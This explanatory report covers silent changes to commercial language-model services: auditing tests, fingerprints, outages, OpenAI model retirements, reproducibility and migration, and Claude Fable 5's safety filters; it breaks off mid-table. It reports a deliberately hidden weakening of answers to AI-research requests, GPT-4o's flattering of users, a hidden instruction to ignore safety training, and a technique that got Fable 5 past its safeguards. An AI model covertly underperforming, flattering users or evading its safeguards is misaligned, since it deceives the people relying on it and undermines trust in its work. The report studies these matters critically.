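*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that is harder to evade. The auditor sends an ordinary user's question to the API once and to their own copy of the model 100 times, scores each answer by how unlikely its words are according to the copy, and checks where the API's answer ranks among the 100. Over many questions, the ranks spread evenly if the two models are the same and bunch up if they differ. Averaged over every mixing rate from none to all, the test caught 4-bit versions of three models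 between 39% and 64% of the time. For 8-bit versions of two of those models, the rate was again about 5%. The test did well at detecting a hidden instruction telling the model to ignore its safety training.

The live results show that these tests can raise false alarms. An older test declared a Mistral model on Hugging Face's service different from the reference in every trial. The service was leaving out the space at the start of each answer, and the difference mostly vanished once Zhu and colleagues put it back. *CertClaim* (2026) makes the broader point that existing audits compare a service with one reference set-up, so they flag an honest provider's change of set-up as a swapped model.

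### Many fingerprints on one dated snapshot

OpenAI once offered customers a more direct check, the system fingerprint. One of its older interfaces returns this string with each answer, and OpenAI describes it as identifying the backend configuration that served the request. For *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 of these strings between March 11 and May 10, 2026. They sent one fixed prompt from one account, in batches of 100 requests, to six model names, four of which were dated snapshots.

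Even the steadiest snapshot, GPT-4o of May 2024, returned 37 different fingerprint strings, and the GPT-4.1 snapshot returned 163. No single string accounted for more than 19% of the answers under any model name. Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that a dated name does not guarantee a fixed configuration, and that an auditor cannot use the fingerprint to tell whether a system is the one someone tested earlier.

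Both conclusions hold, but neither establishes that answers changed. The strings describe OpenAI's servers, and a server may get new software without any effect a customer could notice. The monitoring study gives some reason to think this is common. It followed the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o from June to December 2025 and found no change in its token probabilities. In the spring of 2026, the same snapshot returned 129 fingerprints. The two periods don't overlap, so this evidence is inconclusive. OpenAI has since marked the fingerprint as deprecated and left it out of its newer interface.

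### Causes that providers have admitted

Outsiders can detect by testing that something changed, but usually only the provider knows what. The changes that providers have explained had at least four kinds of cause.

When people suspect a silent update, most imagine that the model's weights have changed. In April 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI later blamed a training update that had given too much importance to users' immediate approval, and it withdrew the update within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the model was called GPT-4o throughout.

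Changing a model's precision means storing its weights in a coarser form, and providers rarely discuss it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) checked seven companies that host models and found that only Together AI publishes the precision it uses. Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq serves the same weights at an undisclosed precision.

Serving faults degrade a model's answers without changing its weights. Anthropic had several in 2025. Willison (2025) noted one that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), describes two more, both of which affected API customers. One degraded some Claude Sonnet 4 answers from August 5 to September 4 and became worse from August 29. The other affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 from August 26 to September 5, and Anthropic later added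 Opus 3 to the list of affected models. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* summarises the three causes given in Anthropic's final report. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have.

According to the log, the problem affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) cite a figure from Anthropic that puts the share at 16% at its peak. Both may be true if the average over the month was far below the peak, but a customer who read only the log would have underestimated the problem.

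Changed default settings alter how a product uses an unchanged model. On April 23, 2026, Anthropic published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, about its own coding agent, and traced a month of complaints to three changes:

| In effect (2026) | What Anthropic changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, to shorten long waits | Users found the agent less intelligent |
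| March 26 to April 10 | Cleared old reasoning from sessions left idle for over an hour; a bug then cleared it at every turn | The agent forgot why it was doing things and repeated itself |
| April 16 to April 20 | Told the model to keep its messages short | A 3% drop on one of the company's coding tests |

Only the second of these was a bug. Anthropic had disclosed the lower effort setting, explaining it in a message inside the product, but most users kept the new default. The company had tested the brevity instruction for weeks without seeing harm. It did not say what share of traffic each change affected. It wrote only that each affected a different slice on a different schedule, which made the combined effect look like a vague general decline.

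These changes affected Claude Code, Anthropic's Cowork product and its kit for building agents, but not the API. The six-person firm with its own scaffold would have avoided all three changes, because its code sets the effort level, keeps the history and supplies the instructions. If the firm had built its agent on Anthropic's kit to save time, its users would have complained for a month without the firm knowing why.

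In both years Anthropic stated that it never intentionally degrades its models. The evidence above fits that statement, since the 2025 faults were accidents and the 2026 changes were mostly misjudged trade-offs. Anthropic later put deliberate, hidden limits on some AI research requests to Claude Fable 5, for safety reasons. Three times in 2025, someone altered the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on X. xAI attributed two of these incidents to rogue employees and one to a bad update.

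### Which causes each method can tell apart

A method can be good at noticing a change and still be unable to name it.

| Method | Changed weights | Changed precision | Serving fault | Changed default settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities over time | Notices very small changes | Should notice | Notices if most requests are affected | Notices only if the first token is affected |
| Border inputs over time | Notices very small changes | Should notice | Notices if most requests are affected | Notices only if the first token is affected |
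| Comparison with a reference copy | Notices another model or substantial fine-tuning | Often notices 4-bit, rarely 8-bit | May notice, even if it is only a missing space | Notices a hidden system prompt |
| OpenAI's system fingerprint | Varies constantly | Varies constantly | Varies constantly | Varies constantly |
| The customer's own test cases | Notices a clear loss of quality | Rarely notices | Notices if it is frequent | Notices if the customer's product uses the setting |

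The researchers expect both tracking methods to detect quantisation, because it changes all the weights, but they did not include any quantised models among the altered ones they tested.

Both tracking methods are poor at detecting faults that affect only some requests. If 16% of requests go wrong, as at the peak in 2025, the average log probability moves by only 16% of the shift in the faulty answers. Those answers would have to shift by more than 6 to push S past 1.0, which means tokens becoming roughly 500 times more or less likely. On a border input, an even split would become about 58 to 42, far short of what the live trial counted as a change. Neither method, as its designers ran it, would be likely to catch a fault like Anthropic's, even if Anthropic returned log probabilities.

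None of the methods reliably separates the four causes. Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell a model update from a change in infrastructure, and they argue that providers should disclose both, since either can break a customer's software. Customers of an open-weight host can investigate further by running the original weights at full precision, at 8 bits and at 4 bits, trying different settings, and checking which version best matches the host's answers. This test is impossible with a closed model because customers don't have the weights.

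Customers of a closed model need the provider's help to identify the cause of a change in its behaviour. Cai and colleagues favour trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a chip that can certify which software and weights are running in them. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using these environments reduced the system's total output by less than 3%. The customer would have to trust the chip's maker, and the provider would have to agree to use them. The hosting company Replicate already has a simpler measure. It labels each version of a model with a code calculated from the version's contents, so a changed version gets a different label.

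Abraham and Bucknall found that none of nine companies that serve their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, offered outsiders a way to verify that the model currently being served is the one described in its published safety tests. Six of the nine also have terms of service that forbid benchmarking or could be read as forbidding it, so a customer may need legal advice before setting up hourly checks.

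## Scheduled shutdowns of OpenAI models and interfaces

OpenAI tells customers in advance when it will shut down a model, and usually suggests a replacement. It lists each model as active (no shutdown date announced), deprecated (still working, but with a shutdown date) or shut down.

OpenAI's minimum notice before a shutdown is six months, or three for specialised variants, unless there are safety or compliance concerns. Between August and November 2026, OpenAI added image-generation models to the three-month group. On November 10, it gave exactly three months' notice for the shutdown of its image model gpt-image-2.

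OpenAI doesn't always seem to keep to these minimums. On October 14, 2026, it announced that GPT-4.1 and the remaining GPT-4o snapshots would shut down on January 14, 2027. These are ordinary dated snapshots, not previews or specialised variants, so customers could expect six months' notice but got three. The listing gives no safety or compliance reason. A customer started a thread about the shutdown on OpenAI's community forum with "without required notice" in the title.

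### The day after a shutdown

On June 6, 2025, OpenAI shut down GPT-4-32k, a version of GPT-4 that accepted longer inputs. Four days later, a developer's program logged error 404 with the code "model_not_found", according to the forum thread *Open AI model gpt-4-32k-0314 can not be accessed*. The message that the model "does not exist or you do not have access to it" would fit a permissions problem just as well, so the developer had to ask the forum whether OpenAI had removed the model. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) describes a more helpful response from another provider, which returned error 410, the web's code for "gone", with the retirement date and a reference number.

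What the user sees depends on how the customer's code handles the error. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied code changes on GitHub that moved software off retired models. In about 8% of the genuine migrations in a hand-checked sample, the program had been failing silently, catching the error and returning an apology, an empty result or, in one program for identifying dog breeds, the answer "Golden Retriever" every time.

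OpenAI emails customers who are actively using a deprecated model, but the email may go to a contractor who created the account and has since left. By November 2026 OpenAI had also added an optional shutdown date to the model list that programs can request. The six-person firm could have its agent check that list every morning.

### The shutdowns of 2026

The main retirements come from the August version of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and the November version.

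| Shutdown | What ends | Announced | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2026 | GPT-4 of March 2023 and two later previews | September 26, 2025 | 6 months |
| July 23, 2026 | Chat and coding variants of GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, among others | April 22, 2026 | 3 months |
| August 26, 2026 | Assistants API | August 2025 | 1 year |
| September 24, 2026 | Sora 2 video models and the Videos API | March 24, 2026 | 6 months |
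| October 23, 2026 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, the first GPT-4o snapshot, o1, o3-mini, o4-mini | April 22, 2026 | 6 months |
| November 30, 2026 | Reusable prompts, Agent Builder, Evals | June 3, 2026 | 6 months |
| December 11, 2026 | GPT-5 and o3 snapshots | June 11, 2026 | 6 months |
| January 14, 2027 | Remaining GPT-4o snapshots, GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | 3 months |

Three of these rows include interfaces or tools. The Assistants API kept customers' conversations and assistant settings on OpenAI's servers, so leaving it meant rewriting code and moving data. In September and October, forum users were still asking how to reach data in old threads and find their old assistant prompts. OpenAI also stored reusable prompts, which customers had to copy into their own code. OpenAI scheduled Evals, its tool for testing models on a customer's own cases, to close eleven days before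 GPT-5 and o3, when users of those models would most need to test a replacement. It pointed customers to another tool, Promptfoo.

For Sora 2 OpenAI named no replacement. A product that made videos with it had to find another company's model or drop the feature.

OpenAI also revises the list after publishing it. It postponed the shutdown of the March 2023 version of GPT-4 to June 2024 at the earliest, then shut it down in March 2026. In August 2026, it listed a speech model from March 2025 as shut down on July 23, but by November it listed the model as deprecated, with a shutdown date of January 6, 2027. The August list also included one GPT-4 Turbo preview twice, as shut down in March and as due to shut down in October. According to the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, the email announcing the April 2026 batch also needed a correction, because a widely used embedding model was not being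 retired.

Between August and November, OpenAI kept the December 11 shutdown date for GPT-5 and o3 but changed the replacements it recommended. For GPT-5, it first recommended GPT-5.5, according to a customer's post in *Clarification needed*, then GPT-5.6 Sol in August and GPT-6.1 Sol by November. A firm that started testing early would have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommended by the deadline. Some replacements are also short-lived. When OpenAI shut down "chatgpt-4o-latest" on February 17, 2026, it recommended "gpt-5.1-chat-latest", which it shut down 156 days later.

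### How long a snapshot lasts

Most snapshot names contain a date, which is close enough to the release date to calculate how long customers could use the model.

| Snapshot | Date in name | Shutdown | Life in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | March 14, 2023 | March 26, 2026 | 36 |
| GPT-4, second version | June 13, 2023 | October 23, 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4o, first version | May 13, 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 29 |
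| o1 | December 17, 2024 | October 23, 2026 | 22 |
| o3 | April 16, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 16 |
| Sora 2, first version | October 6, 2025 | September 24, 2026 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | March 17, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | 12 |

The trend looks steep partly because of how the models were selected. A model released in 2026 can only be on the list if OpenAI has already decided to end it, so longer-lived models from that year are missing. The fall from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is harder to attribute to selection, since both were main models in their time. A customer who adopted GPT-5 on its first day had ten months without a known end date and then six months to stop using it.

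### The Codex withdrawal of 2023

OpenAI's most abrupt model retirement came before it had these rules. In 2021 it released Codex, a family of GPT-3-based models for writing code (unrelated to the coding agent that now has the name), as a free, limited beta. On March 20, 2023, OpenAI announced that Codex would end on March 23.

Researchers had come to depend on Codex. AI Snake Oil's *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models* counted 96 computer-science preprints since August 2021 with "Codex" in the abstract, and considered this an undercount. OpenAI recommended GPT-3.5 instead, but that didn't help anyone checking a published result, because a different answer from the new model could mean that the original paper was wrong or only that the models differ. Willison (2023) thought giving three days' notice of the shutdown was a strategic mistake because it shook developers'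 confidence just as OpenAI's competitors were catching up.

OpenAI partly reversed the decision within days. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills its Codex code model, recommends GPT3.5 instead* quotes a tweet that reads, "We will continue to support it for researchers!" Only researchers could apply, through a form, and OpenAI decided who qualified and granted access for an unspecified "limited period of time". OpenAI's *Outage on code-davinci-002* (2023) records a fifteen-minute failure of the main Codex model on June 2, so OpenAI was still running it then. It shut the model down on January 4, 2024, more than nine months after the original date.

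AI Snake Oil also warned that OpenAI kept snapshots of its newer models for only three months, which left little hope for reproducible research on them. That timing was too pessimistic, since the first GPT-4 snapshot lasted three years.

### Re-running published experiments

Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tried to repeat experiments from two 2024 software-engineering conferences in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*. They examined 85 papers, 69 of which used OpenAI models. Eighteen of those 69 seemed to come with complete code and data, but the team could get only five to run. They repeated most of these experiments 30 times and checked whether the published scores fell within the range of the new ones. Two of the five studies were partly reproducible, and the other three were not reproducible.

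Retired models explain only some of this. Thirty-five of the 85 papers had released no code or data, and another 15 had released too little to use. Among the 18 promising ones, missing files and software version conflicts affected six papers each, while retired models affected five. One of the five studies that ran had done most of its work on the main Codex model, so the team could repeat only a small part of it. (A later paper cites this study as a failure to reproduce any of 85 papers, which overstates it, since the team never got to run most of them.)

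The failures also can't be blamed on changes in the models. In the worst case, a paper had reported that GPT-4 translated 79.9% of Python programs correctly into other languages, but the new runs averaged about 52%. The paper hadn't named its GPT-4 snapshot, so the team used the June 2023 one. The original result may have come from the March version, or something in the set-up may have differed. Nobody can test this now, because OpenAI has shut down both snapshots. In October 2026 it also shut down the GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot that the team used for at least three of the other studies, so those re-runs can't be repeated. Chen and colleagues' 2023 comparison of the March and June models can't be repeated either, because all four snapshots are gone.

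In *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) searched 74,029 papers on language technology and found 20,575 that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. By June 2026, 34% of these had used at least one model that had since been shut down, and for 1,348 papers (7%), all the models they used from these providers had been shut down. The 34% figure is probably much higher now, because 6,513 of the papers mention GPT-4, which OpenAI shut down in October. Only 14% of the mentions gave an exact snapshot.

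In medicine, the delay before publication takes up much of the time a model is available. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 8,931 mentions of models in paper abstracts. About 42% were of models that had already been retired when the paper came out or would be within two years. A third of the 172 papers that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared after Anthropic had retired it. Wolfrath and colleagues sorted the abstracts with a GPT-4o snapshot that OpenAI will shut down in January. Dong and colleagues used an open-weight model for the same task, so anyone with a copy of that model can repeat the sorting.

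Once a model is shut down, nobody can check a claim about its score unless the researchers saved its raw answers. The shutdown doesn't make the claim false, and a finding that holds across many models survives the loss of one. Dong and colleagues want every paper to state how others can check its results after the model is shut down, whether from saved outputs or by comparison with a named open-weight model.

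### What migration involves

A developer whose model is being retired can change the model name in the settings and hope the application still works. Often most of it does, which makes the remaining failures easy to miss.

Tursio, a company whose software turns plain-English questions into database searches, built its product on GPT-4-32k in 2023. When OpenAI deprecated that model with a year's notice, Tursio moved to a preview of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI deprecated with three months' notice. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) reports that Tursio's old prompts had passed every test on the original model but passed only 97.3% on GPT-4.5 and 98% on the next candidate, GPT-4.1. GPT-4.5 sometimes added remarks that the software couldn't read. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and no longer did things the prompt left unsaid, such as sorting by date when a user asked about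 a trend "over time". Tursio rewrote the prompts with explicit rules and more examples, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 in January, so Tursio will have to migrate a third time if it still uses that model.

A newer model can also have new failures even when its average score is higher. Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, tested GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 900 questions, asking each model every question 50 times. They counted a question as better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change was unlikely to be due to chance.

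| Upgrade | Test | Change in average score (points) | Questions clearly better | Questions clearly worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Graduate-level knowledge | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Olympiad mathematics | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Following instructions | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Graduate-level knowledge | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Olympiad mathematics | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
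| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Following instructions | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

When Xu and Wu rescored the instruction test, ignoring small formatting differences, the 3.9-point loss shrank to 0.04. The newer model had done the work but got the format wrong, as with GPT-4's backticks in 2023. Xu and Wu had picked tests on which these models scored neither nearly perfectly nor very poorly, so a product that uses them for easier tasks would probably see fewer changes in either direction.

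Migrating to a new model can improve a product. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells software for call centres, replaced the retiring Claude 3 Haiku in a service that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Some candidate models couldn't reliably produce the structured output the service needed, but several others answered more questions correctly than the old model had. With one of the new models, the old prompt worked about as well as the versions the team rewrote for it. Verint says it has to migrate about once a year for every product built on a retiring model.

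The amount of work depends on what the customer has built. In Kim's data, the median change for an application that only sent prompts was six added lines of code in two files. For an agent, it was 63 lines in five files. The firm with the coding agent would probably face something closer to that. For an application with a fine-tuned model, it was 693 lines in 14 files, though Kim had only 62 such cases.

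Fine-tuned models are the hardest to move because they stay with OpenAI and are shut down with their base model. Customers keep their training examples and could previously use them to fine-tune a newer model, but OpenAI is phasing out that option. On May 7, 2026, it stopped accepting organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July it excluded those that hadn't recently used a fine-tuned model. On January 6, 2027, it will stop creating fine-tuned models for all customers on its self-serve platform. On January 14, it will shut down GPT-4.1 and every model that customers have fine-tuned from it.

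### Notice from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft

| Provider | Generally available models | Previews |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months | As little as 2 weeks |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days, plus a "not sooner than" date for active models | No separate rule given |
| Google | An earliest shutdown date, which Google may later move | At least 2 weeks |

This is Kim's summary of the rules. Anthropic's recent model retirements came 60 to 114 days after they were announced. Google published an end date for Gemini 2.0 Flash when it released the model, and in March 2026 postponed the shutdown from March 31 to June 1.

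Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud and retires them on a separate schedule. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service model deprecations and retirements* defines deprecation as the point when new customers can no longer get a model, though existing customers keep it until retirement. The tracking site *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* recorded a Microsoft schedule that retired GPT-4.1 on October 14, 2026, three months before OpenAI's date. It also listed automatic upgrades for some GPT-4o deployments starting March 9. An automatic upgrade keeps a customer's program running when it would otherwise get an error, but the program then uses a different model.

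Kim estimates that 82% of migrations happened after the shutdown date. The figure was 89% for Anthropic's models, 66% for OpenAI's, and only about 14% for the Assistants API, which had a year of notice. Kim concludes that longer notice prevents breakage. That is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Only about 40% of the late migrations were repairs, and the rest were planned changes or tidying up. One OpenAI preview model had six months' notice and 97% late migrations. Kim also collected the data only about a month after the Assistants API closed, and across the whole study just 27% of late fixes had been made that soon after a shutdown. If the Assistants API followed the same pattern, its true figure would be nearer 40%, still far below Anthropic's.

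Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, a commitment that OpenAI's deprecations page lacks. Anthropic could therefore bring a model back, for instance to let someone check an old result, but the commitment doesn't give customers or researchers any access in the meantime. OpenAI may let some developers, if they are large enough customers, pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date.

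### The providers' reasons

To keep an old model available, a company must keep machines ready for it, even if few people use it. Dong and colleagues, citing Anthropic, say this cost grows with the number of models a company serves. OpenAI gave declining usage as a reason for the retirements it announced in September 2025, and reliability and simpler choice as reasons for those of April 2026. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest and most expensive model when the company scheduled it for removal, according to *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*.

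OpenAI also says that it retires models as it launches safer ones. GPT-4o is the clearest candidate for retirement on safety grounds. VentureBeat reported the view that the model was so prone to flattering users and reinforcing their delusions that it was fundamentally unsafe. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT once, then restored it after users objected. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT again in February but made no change to the API, where the model is due to stay eleven months longer. That delay makes it hard to believe that safety required cutting the API notice to three months.

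Most customers lose little when a provider retires a model. They change a few lines of code and often get a better model. Retirement mainly hurts those who can't simply switch, such as researchers whose results concern one particular model and firms with fine-tuned models. Longer notice would help the firms, and saved outputs or continued access would help the research. Kim found that only about 8% of migrating applications changed provider, and argues that providers could therefore give more notice without much harm to themselves, though with so few applications switching, they would probably gain few customers by doing so.

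## Refusals and weaker answers from Claude Fable 5's safety filters

When OpenAI shuts down a model, every request to it fails, but a safety filter stops only some requests, so its effect can differ greatly between customers of the same model. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the most capable model it had made generally available, with filters that passed questions on certain subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. The same day, it gave a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure companies Claude Mythos 5, which has the same weights but fewer filters. Anthropic promises not to change the weights behind a model name, but it changed Fable 5's filters three times in the next two months.

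### The filters at launch

Anthropic announced safety classifiers for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier detected its subject, Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5 and the user saw a notice. Anthropic disclosed a fourth filter, on the development of frontier AI models, only in the system card, the long document of test results it publishes with each major model.

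The cyber filter has two stages, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A probe screens all traffic by reading the main model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a request. Anything suspicious goes to a separate language model trained for the purpose, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block the conversation. This avoids running a second language model on every request.

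Anthropic had also long filtered biology questions, but only a narrow set related to bioweapons, and it was no longer sure this was enough. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell, and beat specialised protein models despite having no training for the task. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous one. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could not yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a novel weapon, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8.

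Anthropic knew that many of those requests were harmless. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably safe so that fewer dangerous ones get through, and it calls this extra blocking a safety margin. Fable 5's safety margin was much larger than any earlier model's.

In a hypothetical example, ten requests in every million are dangerous. A filter with a narrow margin catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless requests, so per million requests it misses one dangerous request and blocks about 1,000 harmless ones. A filter with a wider margin catches 99% and wrongly blocks 2%, so it misses an average of 0.1 dangerous requests per million and blocks about 20,000 harmless ones. The wider filter therefore blocks roughly 21,000 more harmless requests for each additional dangerous one it stops. That may be justified if the dangerous request could help start an epidemic,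 but not if it would only find a bug that any scanner can find.

Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallback, and that in those sessions the model performed as well as Mythos 5. An individual customer's fallback rate could be far from this average. A firm that writes payroll software might never see a fallback, while a biology firm would see one on most of its requests.

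### What a fallback takes away

The system card's cyber tests give an idea of how much capability a customer loses when Opus 4.8 takes over. In ExploitBench, a model has to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Mythos 5 reached 78% of the milestones and Opus 4.8 reached 40%. In another test, where the model has to find new flaws in open-source software, Mythos 5 could crash 80% of its targets and Opus 4.8 could crash 61.5%. A customer who falls back to Opus 4.8 therefore keeps most of the ability to find flaws but only about half of the ability to exploit them.

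Fable 5's filters flagged 407 of 410 ExploitBench runs, but only after 27 turns on average. A customer's agent could therefore do a lot of work on one model before another model had to take over.

If an API customer has not set up fallback, one blocked request can make an agent fail the whole job. When Anthropic later tested Fable 5 on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, the model scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened. Opus 4.8 has its own cyber filters, so a request to write an exploit could be blocked twice.

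Fallback is a partial revocation when it removes something that worked before. At launch it mostly withheld abilities that Fable 5's customers had never had, so a biologist who used Opus 4.8 on June 8 was no worse off on June 9. Later filter changes could take abilities away from existing customers.

### The hidden limit on AI research

The fourth filter covered work such as building pre-training pipelines, linking many machines to train one model, and designing AI chips. At launch, Fable 5 answered these requests less effectively instead of refusing or redirecting them. Anthropic wrote in the original system card, which Willison (2026) excerpted on June 10, that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

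Anthropic named three possible ways to weaken the answers. Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model. A steering vector is a set of numbers added to the model's activations to push it towards or away from some kind of answer. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small number of weights, often extra ones attached to the model. Each method can make the model's behaviour worse for a chosen customer without removing the capability from the underlying model.

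*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by thezvi, quotes a passage from the card estimating that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent average amounts of traffic, the limit would have affected at least 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer. Anthropic left the estimate out when it rewrote the passage.

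Anyone who read the 319-page card could learn that the limit existed, but nobody could tell when it was affecting their answers. Researchers' methods for detecting silent changes would not have helped. A monitor that sends the letter "x" every hour would never trigger the filter, because its prompts are not about pre-training. A customer's own tests might show poor answers on AI research, but the customer would have no unweakened Fable 5 to compare them with.

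Criticism began within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collected reactions from people who often disagree about AI safety. Nathan Lambert, a researcher on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. He also reproduced the passage in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* on his site, Interconnects. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy supported the argument that AI safety is hype that justifies monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same.

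Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, imagined the model quietly becoming "a bit dumb" when someone used it to build AI for Alzheimer's research. Anthropic had aimed the filter at frontier language models, so it should not have affected such a project. But classifiers make mistakes, and a researcher flagged by mistake would have had no way to find out. This is the strongest point against the hidden limit, because even users in the other 99.97% of traffic could not have known whether a disappointing answer about machine learning had been deliberately weakened.

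Anthropic set the limit because Fable 5 might speed up other developers who build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. The limit also helped enforce Anthropic's existing ban on building competing models. A heading in the revised card calls the measures "competitive use safeguards", which suggests that commercial interest and safety both played a part.

In a statement to developers, reproduced by Willison, Anthropic said it hid the limit because people can probe a visible safeguard to find its edges, so a visible one must be robust, which takes time. It said an invisible one can be narrower and ship sooner, with very few false positives. Anthropic then called hiding the limit "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as with cyber and biology requests, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic updated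 the system card on June 11, two days after the launch.

The limit itself remained, and although Willison welcomed the visibility, he wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether. A spokesperson warned that the change might also bring customers more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers.

### How the boundary moved

A US government order took Fable 5 offline on June 12, just after the visible version began. It came back on July 1 with a stricter cyber filter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the new filter blocks their technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic did not say how much more often.

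Here a customer could lose something it had already been using. The six-person firm from the first section might have had Fable 5 fix a login page on June 10, then found Opus 4.8 doing the same job on July 2. Anthropic said the Amazon technique exposed only routine defensive work that many weaker models could also do. By Anthropic's own account, then, its customers accepted more false alarms so that it could block a low-risk technique.

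After the return, Anthropic also published the categories that its cyber classifiers are trained to tell apart.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, evading detection | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block "a large fraction" |
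| Benign | Debugging, secure coding, fixing known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The list helps builders plan, but flaw-finding remains unpredictable. Builders of a security tool that searches for unknown flaws can't know in advance whether other models could find the next one.

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened its filter. On August 7, it released a retrained classifier that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). With advice from outside experts, it had rewritten the rules for what the classifier should catch and added detailed exemptions for harmless uses. Fable 5 could now help with lab results, symptoms, coursework and some clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged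 that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic promised users of its coding agent, Claude Code, about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session than under Fable 5's previous safeguards. Part of the reduction came from a policy change that lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities, but only in source code, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. The filters still block searching compiled programs for flaws, because attackers often lack the source code and so do this more than defenders. They also block penetration testing and exploit writing, and they still trigger more often than Opus 5's filters.

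Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's updated biology filters. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) listed the 85% reduction among the September changes, but it dated from August. Anthropic now described it as applying to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, so a drug developer would have gained almost nothing from it.

The filters still lowered performance outside these subjects. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 with its filters on scored 55.8%, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with fewer filters, scored 60.9%.

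In a hypothetical example, two companies leave their products unchanged. A medical company's assistant explains lab results and redesigns proteins for research customers. A security company's tool searches clients' source code for flaws and writes an exploit to prove that each flaw is real. Both companies have set up fallback.

| From | Explain a lab result | Redesign a protein | Find a flaw in source code | Write an exploit |
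|---|---|---|---|---|
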